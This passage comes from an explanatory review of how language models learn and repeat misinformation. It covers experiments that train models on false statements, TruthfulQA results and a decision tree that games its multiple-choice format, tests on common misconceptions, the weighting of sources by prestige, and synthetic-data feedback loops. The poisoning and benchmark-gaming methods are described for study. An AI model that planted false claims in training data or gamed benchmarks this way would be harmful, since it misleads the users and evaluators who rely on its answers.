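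Tian and Rizoiu's other case used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the misleading posts generated the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers included the number 183.

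In another experiment, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Training on text about arson arrests led to false assertions in 58% of answers when the text gave the correct number, 24, and in 67% when it gave 183. Training on text that gave 183 but referred to charges led to none. The percentages are rough because the study covers a single story, with three training runs for each condition. But they show that a model can learn the story and its number separately, and that a check for the wrong number would miss more than half of the false answers.

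Later training on true statements repaired direct answers more reliably than decisions. Tian and Rizoiu tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on false statements in place of all the true ones. After corrective training, the model preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements picked the right card in 88.4% of games after the same corrective training. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, the corrected model picked the right card in 82.7% of games. Further training on text that did not mention the affected countries left the false answers in place, as expected, because the loss on that text did not penalise them.

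## Do current models repeat popular misconceptions?

Recent models reject many well-known misconceptions when asked about them directly, but they still repeat some and can fail to correct a misconception built into a question. The causes are harder to establish than in the controlled experiments, where researchers chose how often a false claim appeared in the training text. With a released model, researchers can usually test only its answers.

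### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was truthful. The best model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access answered 250 of them and was truthful on 94%. The gap was wider for answers that were both truthful and informative, at 21% for the model and 87% for the person.

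Lin and colleagues distinguish two sources of false answers. The first is that a model has not learned a task well enough from its training text. GPT-3, for example, answered 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. A larger model should make fewer such mistakes. The second source is imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have a high probability in the training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest of four GPT-3 models replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

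A larger model can produce more imitative falsehoods because it matches its corpus more closely. Suppose that 60% of the relevant text gives the superstition and the rest gives one plain answer. A small model that has learned this poorly might give the superstition a probability of 0.45, and a larger one 0.58. At a temperature of zero, which Lin and colleagues used, the small model would give the plain answer and the larger one the superstition. They found that the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, a set of open models similar to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

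The larger models might instead have failed because the questions were confusingly worded. Lin and colleagues had tried many of the questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right, which could have left questions with wording that confused it. But GPT-Neo/J, which they had not used to select questions, showed the same trend. Rewording the questions made little difference to the scores, and when the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. These results make confusing wording an unlikely explanation for most of the errors. However, Lin and colleagues did not count how often the training text gave each false answer, so the link to claim frequency remains an inference.

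A claim can also be common in text without being widely believed. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) cites earlier research showing that texts mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, because everyone knows that bananas are yellow. Similarly, few writers report that a smashed mirror leaves broken glass, so the superstition that smashing one brings bad luck could dominate text about smashed mirrors even if hardly anyone believes it.

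### What newer scores measure

The trend with size has since reversed. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) tested models on a version where each question has one true and one false answer to choose from. They judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to be close to human level, although nobody had measured human performance on that version. The most capable models now often score highest. Even pretrained-only models seem to improve with size, but the researchers are unsure whether this holds when models have to write their own answers. LLM Stats' *TruthfulQA Leaderboard* ranks 17 models, with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE-instruct first at 77.5% and small models from IBM and Microsoft next, so it is of little use for judging the strongest models of 2026.

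High scores on the multiple-choice versions don't necessarily show that a model knows the facts. The original version paired each true answer with four or five false ones, some of which were paraphrases of each other. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. Lin, Chua and Evans introduced the two-answer version in response. They argue that models had not been exploiting the flaw much, because nearly all of them scored higher with two options than with more. This is weak evidence, since guessing gives 50% with two options and at most 20% with five or six.

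In the newer version, the wording of an answer also helps reveal whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and the number of negative words. Without access to the question, the classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of answers as true or false, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Negative words mattered most, with "nothing", for example, appearing in 61 true answers and no false ones. This pattern is hard to avoid entirely, because the right answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens.

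*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a program for judging whether one text supports another usually scored the false answers higher than the true ones, because the false ones sounded more confident.

Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs whose cues most clearly revealed the answer, leaving 476 on which their classifier was right only 52.2% of the time. Fourteen open models ranked in a similar order on the full and cleaned sets (correlation 0.915). But a ranking can stay the same even if every score is inflated, so this doesn't show how much the cues help.

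The effect is clearer for models trained on the benchmark. Namjoo and colleagues used its answers to train classifiers built on existing language models, then tested them on 131 new answer pairs in which the false answer had the style of a typical true one. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer 27% of the time after training on the full set and 45% after training on the cleaned set. Lin, Chua and Evans note that developers may train models on TruthfulQA or similar questions after pretraining. A high score today could therefore partly reflect training on questions about these misconceptions.

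### Tests on other misconceptions

Results on other subjects are mixed. *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (2023) tested two early chatbots on 122 misconceptions. ChatGPT refuted 70.5% of them and Google's Bard refuted 72.1%. In August 2026, the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

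The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported less favourable results the same month. Several models repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity published articles about them. Recent news is a different problem from an old misconception, because a chatbot's information about it may come only from a web search and not from pretraining.

In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) report that models make more mistakes about autism than people do. They gave 28 statements, 18 of them myths, to 178 people in Spain and to the May 2025 versions of three models they identify only as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. They report an error rate of 36.2% for the people and an average of 44.8% for the models (41.6%, 44.1% and 48.7%).

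That comparison is much less reliable than it looks from the percentages. People rated each statement from 1 to 5, and only a 4 or 5 counted as agreement, so someone unsure about a myth was not counted as wrong. The models' answers were scored as percentages of agreement, so an unsure model could be counted as partly wrong. The published results for individual statements also imply that people were wrong only about 24% of the time. Averaging people's agreement with all the statements, true and false, gives 37%, which is close to the reported 36.2%. If the published figures are averages of this kind, they are not error rates, and the models' higher figure could come partly from agreeing with true statements.

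The study also cannot show how the models compare with experts, because it had no expert group. The participants were members of the public, though most had a university degree and a fifth were close to someone with autism. The results do not cover current models either.

### Famous names and false beliefs

Some wrong answers are popular in a different sense, because they contain a familiar name rather than a common belief. When asked who directed an obscure film, a model may name a famous director who had nothing to do with it. Perhaps no document makes that claim, so its claim frequency may be zero. The model has filled a gap in its knowledge with a familiar name.

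In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in questions about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured the popularity of a person or place by counting its linked Wikipedia pages in different languages. About 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, depending on the topic, were more popular than the right answer. About 20% to 40% appeared in more Wikipedia articles with the subject of the question than the right answer did, as when the model named a film's producer instead of its director.

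The first range is less striking than it looks. If wrong answers were drawn at random from the same pool as right ones, they would be the more popular of the two about half the time. The typical popularity of GPT-3.5's wrong answers shows how much the pattern depends on the subject:

| Question | Median popularity of the right answer | Median popularity of the wrong answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed the film? | 21 | 5 |
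| Who performed the song? | 31.5 | 39 |
| Where was the player born? | 75 | 186 |

For films, the typical wrong answer was much less famous than the right one. The model's bias toward famous names was strongest for birthplaces, where it was least accurate and often gave the same few cities.

Ni and colleagues also found that, for films and songs, models gave a higher probability to wrong answers that appeared more often with the subject of the question. This link did not weaken as Qwen2.5 models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters. A high probability can therefore reflect familiar associations rather than wide agreement on the answer.

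Popularity can be a reasonable guide when a model doesn't know the answer. Zotos and colleagues estimated how common each option in three sets of science exam questions was in large collections of text. Always choosing the most common option, without looking at the question, scored up to 9 percentage points above random guessing. This method fails when the right answer is obscure, such as a little-known film or player. More text about that answer should help, but more text about a widespread misconception helps only if enough of it gives the right answer.

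### Why models reject some misconceptions

Models may reject some misconceptions because their training corpus also contains debunkings. People seldom write at length that cracking your knuckles is harmless except to correct someone, but fact-checkers, doctors and encyclopedias do write such corrections. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel report a pattern that fits this explanation: models did better on widely debunked myths, such as that screens cause autism, than on myths about autistic people's feelings and social lives. The paper does not give the models' scores on individual statements. Full Fact's results show that publishing a correction is not always enough, perhaps because the models had not found it or learned from it. None of these studies counted debunkings in a training corpus, so the explanation is plausible but largely untested.

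The wording of a question can give debunkings more influence on a model's answer. Suppose that 900 documents mention in passing that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and 100 others ask directly whether it does, 80 of which answer correctly. Only 8% of the documents are right, but a model that has learned what usually follows the direct question would give the correct answer a probability of 0.80. If a user instead asks how to treat arthritis caused by knuckle-cracking, the question resembles the 900 documents, and the model is more likely to accept the myth.

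Several experiments support part of this account. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues propose that models learn to recognise groups of truthful and untruthful writers from features their texts share. Before a model answered, the researchers could predict from its internal values whether the answer would be truthful. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), a study of ten models, concludes that internal signals of truth rely on superficial resemblance to familiar text, so unfamiliar wording may weaken them.

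Models also sometimes distinguish popular opinion from their own answer. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most people would. Claude 3 Opus disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree. Such splits occurred on only about 10% of statements on average, mostly sayings with no clear right answer.

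Models can fail badly when a question presupposes a myth. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 585 questions written in the voice of patients and their families. In one, someone had heard that their mother's advanced lymphoma would go untreated and wanted to know what to expect. Even advanced lymphoma is in fact treatable and sometimes curable. Gemini 1.5 Pro fully corrected the false assumption in 27.2% of the questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 19.8% and GPT-4o in 5.8%.

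These figures do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Zhu and colleagues kept almost only questions that one of those three models had already failed. In a separate test on 25 real patient questions, cancer doctors rated GPT-4 Turbo's answers 4.13 out of 5 on average and social workers' answers 3.20. However, they noticed the same weakness in this test. The researchers did not ask the models about the same myths directly, so they can't tell how many failures came from the wording rather than missing knowledge.

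Pressure from a user can have a similar effect. The University of Arizona's *Study* of seven models, announced in September 2026, found that they yielded to misinformed arguments over the course of a conversation. A test that asks only a single question might miss this weakness.

Prompt wording can also make a model more cautious without making it better informed. In Lin and colleagues' original tests, changing the prompt had a large effect on how often GPT-3 avoided false statements, but not on how often its answers were both true and informative. The change mostly replaced false answers with uninformative ones.

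The evidence that training after pretraining helps is stronger. Lin, Chua and Evans found that models with only pretraining scored well below chat models that matched them on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Part of the gap might exist because chat models follow the test's format better. But Joshi and colleagues found that further training on one set of facts made a model more truthful on other topics, so developers don't need to correct every misconception separately.

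This training is only as good as its examples and ratings. If the people who rate a model's replies believe a myth, they will reward answers that repeat it. They may also prefer a sympathetic reply to one that challenges the question. All the models Zhu and colleagues tested had been through such training but still left most of the false assumptions uncorrected.

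## When is it better to follow prestigious sources than the majority?

When a misconception appears in more documents than the truth, counting documents gives the wrong answer, and giving more weight to reliable sources may correct it. Reliability is hard to judge directly, so people often rely on prestige, the respect and attention that a source receives from others. Following prestigious sources works better than following the majority if they earned their prestige by being right, and if the ordinary sources are few or mostly repeat one another. Language models also learn to favour some kinds of source, but in experiments they come to favour those that agree with the rest of their training text, so this preference can reproduce the majority's errors.

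### Why people defer to skilled individuals

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, trace prestige to people's need to learn from one another. Natural selection favoured learners who could identify and copy the most successful members of their group. Copying a difficult skill well takes long and close contact, so learners began to offer experts praise, help and other favours to gain it. Once this was common, newcomers who could not yet judge anyone's skill could start by copying whoever received the most deference.

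Deference is evidence of a person's knowledge only when it is voluntary. People also submit out of fear to those who threaten them, which Henrich and Gil-White call dominance.

Skill is what a person can do, success is what they achieve, and prestige is how others respond to them. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* points out that the people who lack a skill have the most to learn but find it hardest to recognise, and that success can be a matter of luck.

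Suppose a good hunter brings back game on 30% of days and an average hunter on 20%. Someone who watches both for one day, and tosses a coin if they do equally well, picks the better hunter only 55% of the time. After 100 days, that rises to about 95%. A newcomer can't wait that long, but the rest of the group has already seen those days. *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust*, a study of Maasai herders in Tanzania, cites this averaging over many performances as a reason to rely on prestige. The averaging works only if people formed their opinions separately, and it fails in an information cascade, where most people admire the hunter because others do.

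Learners also can't easily tell which of an expert's habits matter. A hunter's success may depend on his bows, his tracking or how well he sleeps. Henrich and Gil-White therefore expected people to copy prestigious individuals broadly, including useless habits such as carrying a lucky charm. The same tendency would lead people to trust prestigious individuals in fields where their prestige doesn't indicate accuracy, as when people take medical advice from an actor.

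Experiments have found that people follow prestigious figures outside their field less than the theory predicts. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) reviews an experiment in which children aged three and four saw bystanders pay attention to one adult and ignore another. The children then followed the first adult's preferences, but only in the field where they had seen that adult express preferences, such as food. In *Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021), adults taking a quiz could see how often others had copied each player. They strongly preferred counts from the same topic to counts from all topics together. But when the only alternative was a random player number, they chose counts from an unrelated topic. People seem to fall back on prestige from another field when they have nothing better to go on.

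### Does prestige track skill?

Jiménez and Mesoudi found mixed evidence that prestigious people know more. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with a reputation as good hunters did better on tests of archery, bow-drawing strength and knowledge of animal calls, but not eyesight. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, good hunters were highly respected, but schooling and fluent Spanish predicted influence at village meetings. Hunting had become less important there, and people may keep respecting a skill after it stops being useful.

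Another study of the Tsimane found no link between men's importance in the village and their knowledge of medicinal plants, but its measures were weak. Most of the men villagers named as important held formal positions, so the study partly measured power. It also treated the most common answer about each plant as correct, and Jiménez and Mesoudi object that this answer might be wrong.

Laboratory experiments can control where prestige comes from. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) had 269 people answer 100 quiz questions in groups of up to ten. Players could copy someone else's answer to any question instead of giving their own. In some groups, players at first saw one another's scores when deciding whom to copy, so the most-copied players tended to be the best. In other groups, they saw only random player numbers. Later, players could look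 up how often each person had been copied. They preferred this information to the random numbers only in groups where it reflected scores, and they preferred the scores themselves when those were available.

People sometimes rely on false signs of prestige. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe an earlier experiment in which participants designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long others had supposedly spent looking at each design. The experimenters had made these times up, but participants relied on them as much as on the designs' actual scores.

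The most detailed measurements come from *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (Morgan, Watson and colleagues, 2026), in which 800 people, in groups of ten, judged whether a brief display contained more blue or more yellow dots. Participants working alone answered correctly about 65% of the time. In 40 of the 50 rounds, each participant also had to choose a group member to copy. Before choosing, they saw how often others had copied each member and how accurate each had been in the last one, three, five or ten rounds.

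| Rounds of accuracy shown | Weight on prestige relative to accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.40 |

Participants relied most on prestige when they knew least about accuracy, which was also when prestige was least informative, because the people who conferred it had little evidence either. When participants saw only one round, the link between a person's prestige and accuracy was weak and uncertain, and several poor performers gained many followers. The link was about five times as strong when they saw ten rounds. Relying on prestige after one round may still have been reasonable, since a single past answer reveals very little. But a reader who trusts a famous source because they can't check its claim should ask whether the people who made the source famous were able to check.

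Prestige also reinforces itself. In the experiment, a person's prestige-based influence grew roughly as the number of times others had copied them, raised to the power 2.76, so someone copied twice as often had almost seven times as much of it. This exponent plays the same role as f in the formula for conformist copying, but applies to people instead of answers. Morgan and colleagues also simulated a population of equally skilled people. When people could follow anyone regardless of distance, an exponent of 1.5 was enough to make the whole population eventually defer to one individual.

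### How much weight should a reliable source get?

If the accuracy of each source is known, probability theory gives the best way to combine them. Take a question with two answers, A and B, that are equally likely at the outset. A source that is right with probability p will give answer A with probability p if A is true, and with probability 1 − p if B is true. Its support for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p). Each further independent source multiplies the odds again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source adds to its own answer a weight of

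log(p/(1 − p))

The answer whose sources have the larger total weight is more likely to be correct. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in 1982. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because its support for an answer is evidence against it.

A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 55% of the time has a weight of 0.20, so the first counts as much as about 11 of the second. As with a simple majority, only the size of the lead matters, but here the lead is the difference in total weight. If the more accurate source gives answer A and ten of the less accurate ones all give B, A is still slightly more likely, at 55%. With an eleventh source against it, the chances are almost exactly even.

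The good source is more accurate than the majority of 11 ordinary ones, which is right just 63% of the time because the 11 usually disagree. It takes about 160 independent ordinary sources for the majority to match the good source's 90% accuracy, so following the majority is better only when there are more than that. Even a very large crowd may not be enough if its members' errors are correlated, since a correlation of 0.01 makes it equivalent to at most 100 independent sources.

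The advantage of a good source also depends on the number of possible answers. If there are k possible answers and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the weight for a source that is right with probability p becomes log(p(k − 1)/(1 − p)). As k grows, agreement among ordinary sources becomes stronger evidence, because independent sources are less likely to make the same mistake.

| Accuracy of an ordinary source | Ordinary sources that equal one source right 90% of the time, with two answers | The same, with ten answers |
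|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.60 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.70 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.80 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

When errors are scattered across many wrong answers, two ordinary sources that independently give the same date are better evidence than one excellent source that gives a different date. Weighting sources by reliability matters most when there is only one popular wrong answer. If ordinary sources are right less than half the time on such a question, one good source is more reliable than the majority of them, however many there are.

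All of this assumes that the learner can identify the more accurate source. Suppose it can observe only prestige, and that half of the prestigious sources are right 90% of the time while the other half are right 55% of the time, like ordinary sources. A prestigious source is then right 72.5% of the time on average and is worth about five ordinary ones instead of 11. If only one in five prestigious sources is right 90% of the time and the rest are no better than ordinary, a prestigious source is worth about 2.4 ordinary ones.

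Trusting a prestigious source can be worse than ignoring prestige if the source is no more accurate than the others. Imagine 11 sources that are each right 55% of the time, one of which is prestigious for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A learner who gives that source a weight of 11 will always follow it, because the other ten can't outvote it. The learner is then right 55% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple majority.

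Prestigious sources can also share an error, since experts are especially likely to have read the same textbooks. Ten independent sources that are each right 90% of the time would outweigh a 109-source lead among ordinary sources, and their majority would be wrong on only about one question in 1,000. If all ten took the claim from the same textbook, they would outweigh a lead of just ten, and all of them would be wrong on one question in ten. A learner that counts them as ten independent sources will be far too confident.

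### How models come to trust a style or a source

Developers don't normally give a model a list of accurate sources, but documents carry clues to their origin. Li and colleagues tested several such clues by further training models on conflicting biographies of invented people. When a biography in newspaper style contradicted one in social-media style, LLaMA-2-7B gave the newspaper version the higher probability in 60.7% of test statements. It favored correctly spelled versions over poorly spelled ones in 59.5%. It favored newspaper and scientific-report versions about equally when those two conflicted.

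The preference for newspapers over social media was 77.6% for dates of birth but only 52.5% for employers. It also varied by model, averaging 57.2% and 60.1% in two Chinese models and 77.3% in Pythia-6.9B. The preference was stronger in larger Pythia models. The models also learned faster from newspaper-style and scientific text when nothing contradicted it.

Li and colleagues suggest that models favour features of texts that tend to agree with other texts. In pretraining, a newspaper's statements will usually match those of many other documents, while a novel's often won't. To test the idea, they added biographies of other people in which a newspaper-style text and a novel-style text disagreed, along with neutral-style texts that supported one version or the other. When equal numbers of neutral texts supported each version, the preference for newspaper style disappeared. When the neutral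 texts supported the novel-style version nine times out of ten, the preference reversed, and the model favoured the novel-style version even for people about whom no neutral text existed.

In a similar experiment, the clue was a number rather than a style or a name. Every text cited a publication called "Global News", with volume numbers below 1,000 on one side and above 1,000 on the other. The model came to prefer whichever range had more support. It needed repeated training to learn such preferences. With named newspapers, the preferences kept growing until about the tenth pass through the data.

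Agreement with the majority is a good sign of accuracy only where the majority is usually right. On questions with two answers, let a be the probability that the majority is right and p the probability that a given source is. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

When the majority is right 90% of the time (a = 0.9), a source that is right 90% of the time agrees with it on 82% of questions, and one that is right 60% of the time agrees on 58%, so the more accurate source looks more trustworthy. When a is 0.4, as it might be on a subject full of misconceptions, the figures are 42% and 48%, and the less accurate source looks more trustworthy. A source that copies the majority always agrees with it, so it looks the most trustworthy in both cases, although it adds no information. A model that learns which sources to trust from their agreement with the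 majority can therefore inherit the majority's errors.

Following prestigious sources could help a model correct the majority's errors. Most documents are right about most things, so a careful encyclopedia usually agrees with them. If a model learns to trust the encyclopedia on those subjects, that trust may carry over to the few where the encyclopedia is right and the majority is wrong. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, the competing versions were equally common, so trust only had to break a tie. Nobody has measured how many ordinary documents a trusted one can outweigh in training.

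Joshi and colleagues propose that models recognise groups of truthful writers, or "personas", which implies a similar prediction about new subjects. They tested this by training models on invented arithmetic, in which simulated writers attached either a true or a false meaning to each symbol. The models extended truthfulness to new symbols only if the same writers tended to be truthful about many symbols. If each writer was right about some symbols and wrong about others, with no pattern, the models had no truthful group to learn.

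The truth has an advantage when unreliable writers make different mistakes, because then only the truthful writers resemble one another. But believers in a conspiracy theory also share a vocabulary and a set of claims, so a model can learn to imitate them just as well. Which group the model imitates depends on the prompt and on later training.

### Repetition against credibility in a prompt

Models also have to choose between sources when they answer questions from documents in the prompt, as chatbots with web search do. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or organisation. They measured how much a model's probability for an answer changed when they attributed each table to an invented source. The models therefore could not rely on what they already knew about the subjects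 or the sources.

The models generally ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social-media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 ranked newspapers higher when they had a larger circulation and social-media users higher when they had more followers. Follower counts are close to prestige in Henrich and Gil-White's sense, since they are the number of people who have chosen to pay attention to someone. Academic titles had only a weak effect.

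Schuster and colleagues next tested three ways of setting social-media support against a government table. The figures measure how far the models' average preference moved from a baseline in which a single user contradicted the government.

| Support for the social-media answer | Average change | Answer the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
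| One table attributed to both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

Siding with two users against one agency can be right. If the agency is right 90% of the time, two independent users who agree deserve more weight than the agency when each is right 80% of the time, but less when each is right 70% of the time. However, the first two rows of the table contain the same information, since two users back the answer in each, so a consistent reader would treat them alike. In the third row, the second table adds nothing. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many sources were behind it.

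Instructing the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success training Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and preserved most of the model's preferences between sources. Asking a model which source it trusts is a poor substitute for testing it, because in 38 of 195 comparisons a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it showed when choosing between tables.

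These results concern text in the prompt, not training. Repetition in pretraining is similar in that it depends on the number of documents rather than the number of authors, but a model could respond to repetition in one setting and not in the other. The models also had to pick an answer without reasoning first. When Schuster and colleagues let them decline to answer, most still answered, and the ranking of sources hardly changed.

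Repeated contradiction can also make a model answer wrongly about facts it knows. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested a Qwen3 model on 995 questions it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Its accuracy fell to 33.8% when the prompt contained misleading text. In another test, the prompt showed other AI agents giving the same wrong answer. As the number of agents grew, accuracy fell from 76% to 60% on facts where the model did poorly on related questions, and from 90% to 80% on facts where it did well on them. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that false claims are harder to teach a model when they conflict with much else it has learned.

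### The preferences of people who build corpora

Developers also apply a prestige bias when they choose training data. In 2019, OpenAI built GPT-2's training corpus from web pages linked in posts on the discussion site Reddit, using only posts that other users' votes had given a score of at least three. That score is a simple measure of deference, although Reddit users vote for what is funny or interesting as well as for what is true.

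For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia articles, books and web pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts from ordinary web text, and used it to filter a much larger crawl of the web. Such a filter scores a page by how closely it resembles text that people already respect. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter and applied it to American high-school newspapers. It favoured those from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. They also found that its scores did not line up with the factual reliability of news sources, since an unreliable source can imitate the style of respected writing more easily than it can imitate accuracy.

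Developers can also repeat favoured sources. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but only 44% of the filtered web crawl, so a statement in Wikipedia counted nearly eight times as much as the same statement on a web page. That ratio would be right under the formula for two answers if web pages were right 55% of the time, Wikipedia were right 82% of the time, and all errors were independent. If Wikipedia's accuracy on such questions were 95%, the right weight for it would be almost twice as large.

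One fixed ratio can't suit every question. A weight of eight lets a single article outvote seven web pages, which may settle an obscure date but will do little against a myth that appears on thousands of pages. If the article is wrong, the ratio gives its mistake extra weight, and pages that copied the article add more. Wikipedia's accuracy also varies by subject, so a weight based on its average accuracy is too low for some subjects and too high for others.

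A third option is to label documents with their source and let the model learn how much weight to give each source. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li reported in 2024 that when most of a model's corpus was junk, adding a website's name to the start of each document greatly increased how much the model remembered from useful sites. The labels didn't indicate which sites were useful. But the useful sites repeated their facts often and the junk hardly did, so the experiment doesn't show that labels help a model distinguish a true claim from an equally common false one.

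The position of a label also matters. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models learned to represent the two groups of newspapers differently when the newspaper's name came before each biography, but not when it came after. A language model predicts each word only from the words before it, so a name at the end cannot affect how it learns the claim. Many web pages and articles list their sources at the bottom.

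## What happens to the majority view when models write part of the training text?

When models write at a low sampling temperature, the majority answer is more common in their output than in the text they learned from. If later models train on enough of that output, a false majority can persist even after most human writers have the right answer. Repeated training on synthetic text also removes rare claims by chance and lets model biases build up. Researchers call several of these effects model collapse, though most experiments on it measure the loss of variety rather than accuracy.

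### A simple model of the feedback

The following model is an illustration and does not describe any real corpus. Take a question with two possible answers. Each new language model matches its corpus exactly, and its output then makes up part of the next corpus. Let p be the share of statements in the current corpus that are right, h the share of human-written statements that are right, and s the share of the next corpus that is synthetic. Then

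p(next) = (1 − s)h + s·f(p)

where f is the formula for the effect of temperature on a two-answer question. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the mix of human and synthetic training data with an equation of the same form.

At T = 1, f(p) equals p, so the synthetic text has the same mix of answers as the previous corpus. Each round therefore multiplies the gap between the corpus and human writing by s, and the share of right answers settles at h. With s = 0.8 and h = 0.55, a share that starts at 0.40 reaches 0.53 after ten rounds. Synthetic text slows this correction but prevents it only if there is no human text.

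Lower temperatures change the share of right statements at which the corpus settles. Suppose that 40% of human statements are right, that half of each new corpus is synthetic, and that models write at T = 0.5. The first model gives the right answer 31% of the time, so the next corpus has a right share of 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.35. The share then falls to 0.32, then to 0.29, and settles at 0.25. By then the model gives the right answer only 10% of the time, although human writers are still right 40% of the time.

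If 60% of human statements are right, the share of right statements in the corpus settles at 75%, and the model gives the right answer 90% of the time. This feedback raises accuracy on questions where most people are right and lowers it where most are wrong.

### False majorities that sustain themselves

With more synthetic text, the result can depend on the share of right answers in the starting corpus. Let s = 0.8 and h = 0.55, again with T = 0.5. If the share starts above about 0.48, it settles near 0.90. If it starts lower, it settles near 0.13, even though most human statements are right. A model trained on the corpus with the 0.13 share gives the right answer 2% of the time.

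A corpus could end up below the tipping point because the evidence changed. Suppose that at first only 40% of human statements give the right year for a bridge's opening. With the same s and T, the share of correct statements in the corpus settles at 0.09. Historians then find the original records, and the correct share of human statements rises to 55%. The share in the corpus rises only to 0.13, because four-fifths of the corpus comes from models that learned the old majority answer. This entrenchment would end only if more than about 88% of human statements were right, or if the synthetic share fell below about 61%. A correct majority is entrenched in the same way, and would last until fewer than about 12% of human statements were right.

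The condition for two outcomes is simplest when human writers are evenly divided (h = 0.5). Near an even split, sharpening multiplies a small lead by 1/T. Only a share s of the next corpus is synthetic, so the lead in the whole corpus is multiplied by s/T. If s is smaller than T, the lead shrinks and the corpus returns to an even split. If s is larger than T, the lead grows, and whichever answer happened to be ahead becomes the lasting majority. At T = 0.5 the results are:

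| Synthetic share of each new corpus | Share of right answers in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.34 or 0.66 |
| 0.60 | 0.28 or 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 or 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 or 0.97 |

Near T = 0, very little synthetic text is needed to keep a false answer in the majority. If 55% of human statements are right and 10% of the corpus comes from models that always give the false majority answer, then 0.9 × 0.55 = 49.5% of all statements are right. The false answer keeps its majority, so the next model gives it too.

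These thresholds are not forecasts, because real language models don't match their corpora exactly, and a model that could recognise synthetic text might learn to treat it separately. On the other hand, training after pretraining often concentrates a model's answers, so its output can be less varied than the temperature setting suggests. The thresholds also depend on the assumption that people write independently of machines. If people repeat what chatbots tell them, h falls along with p, and a false majority becomes harder to dislodge.

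### Rare claims disappear by chance

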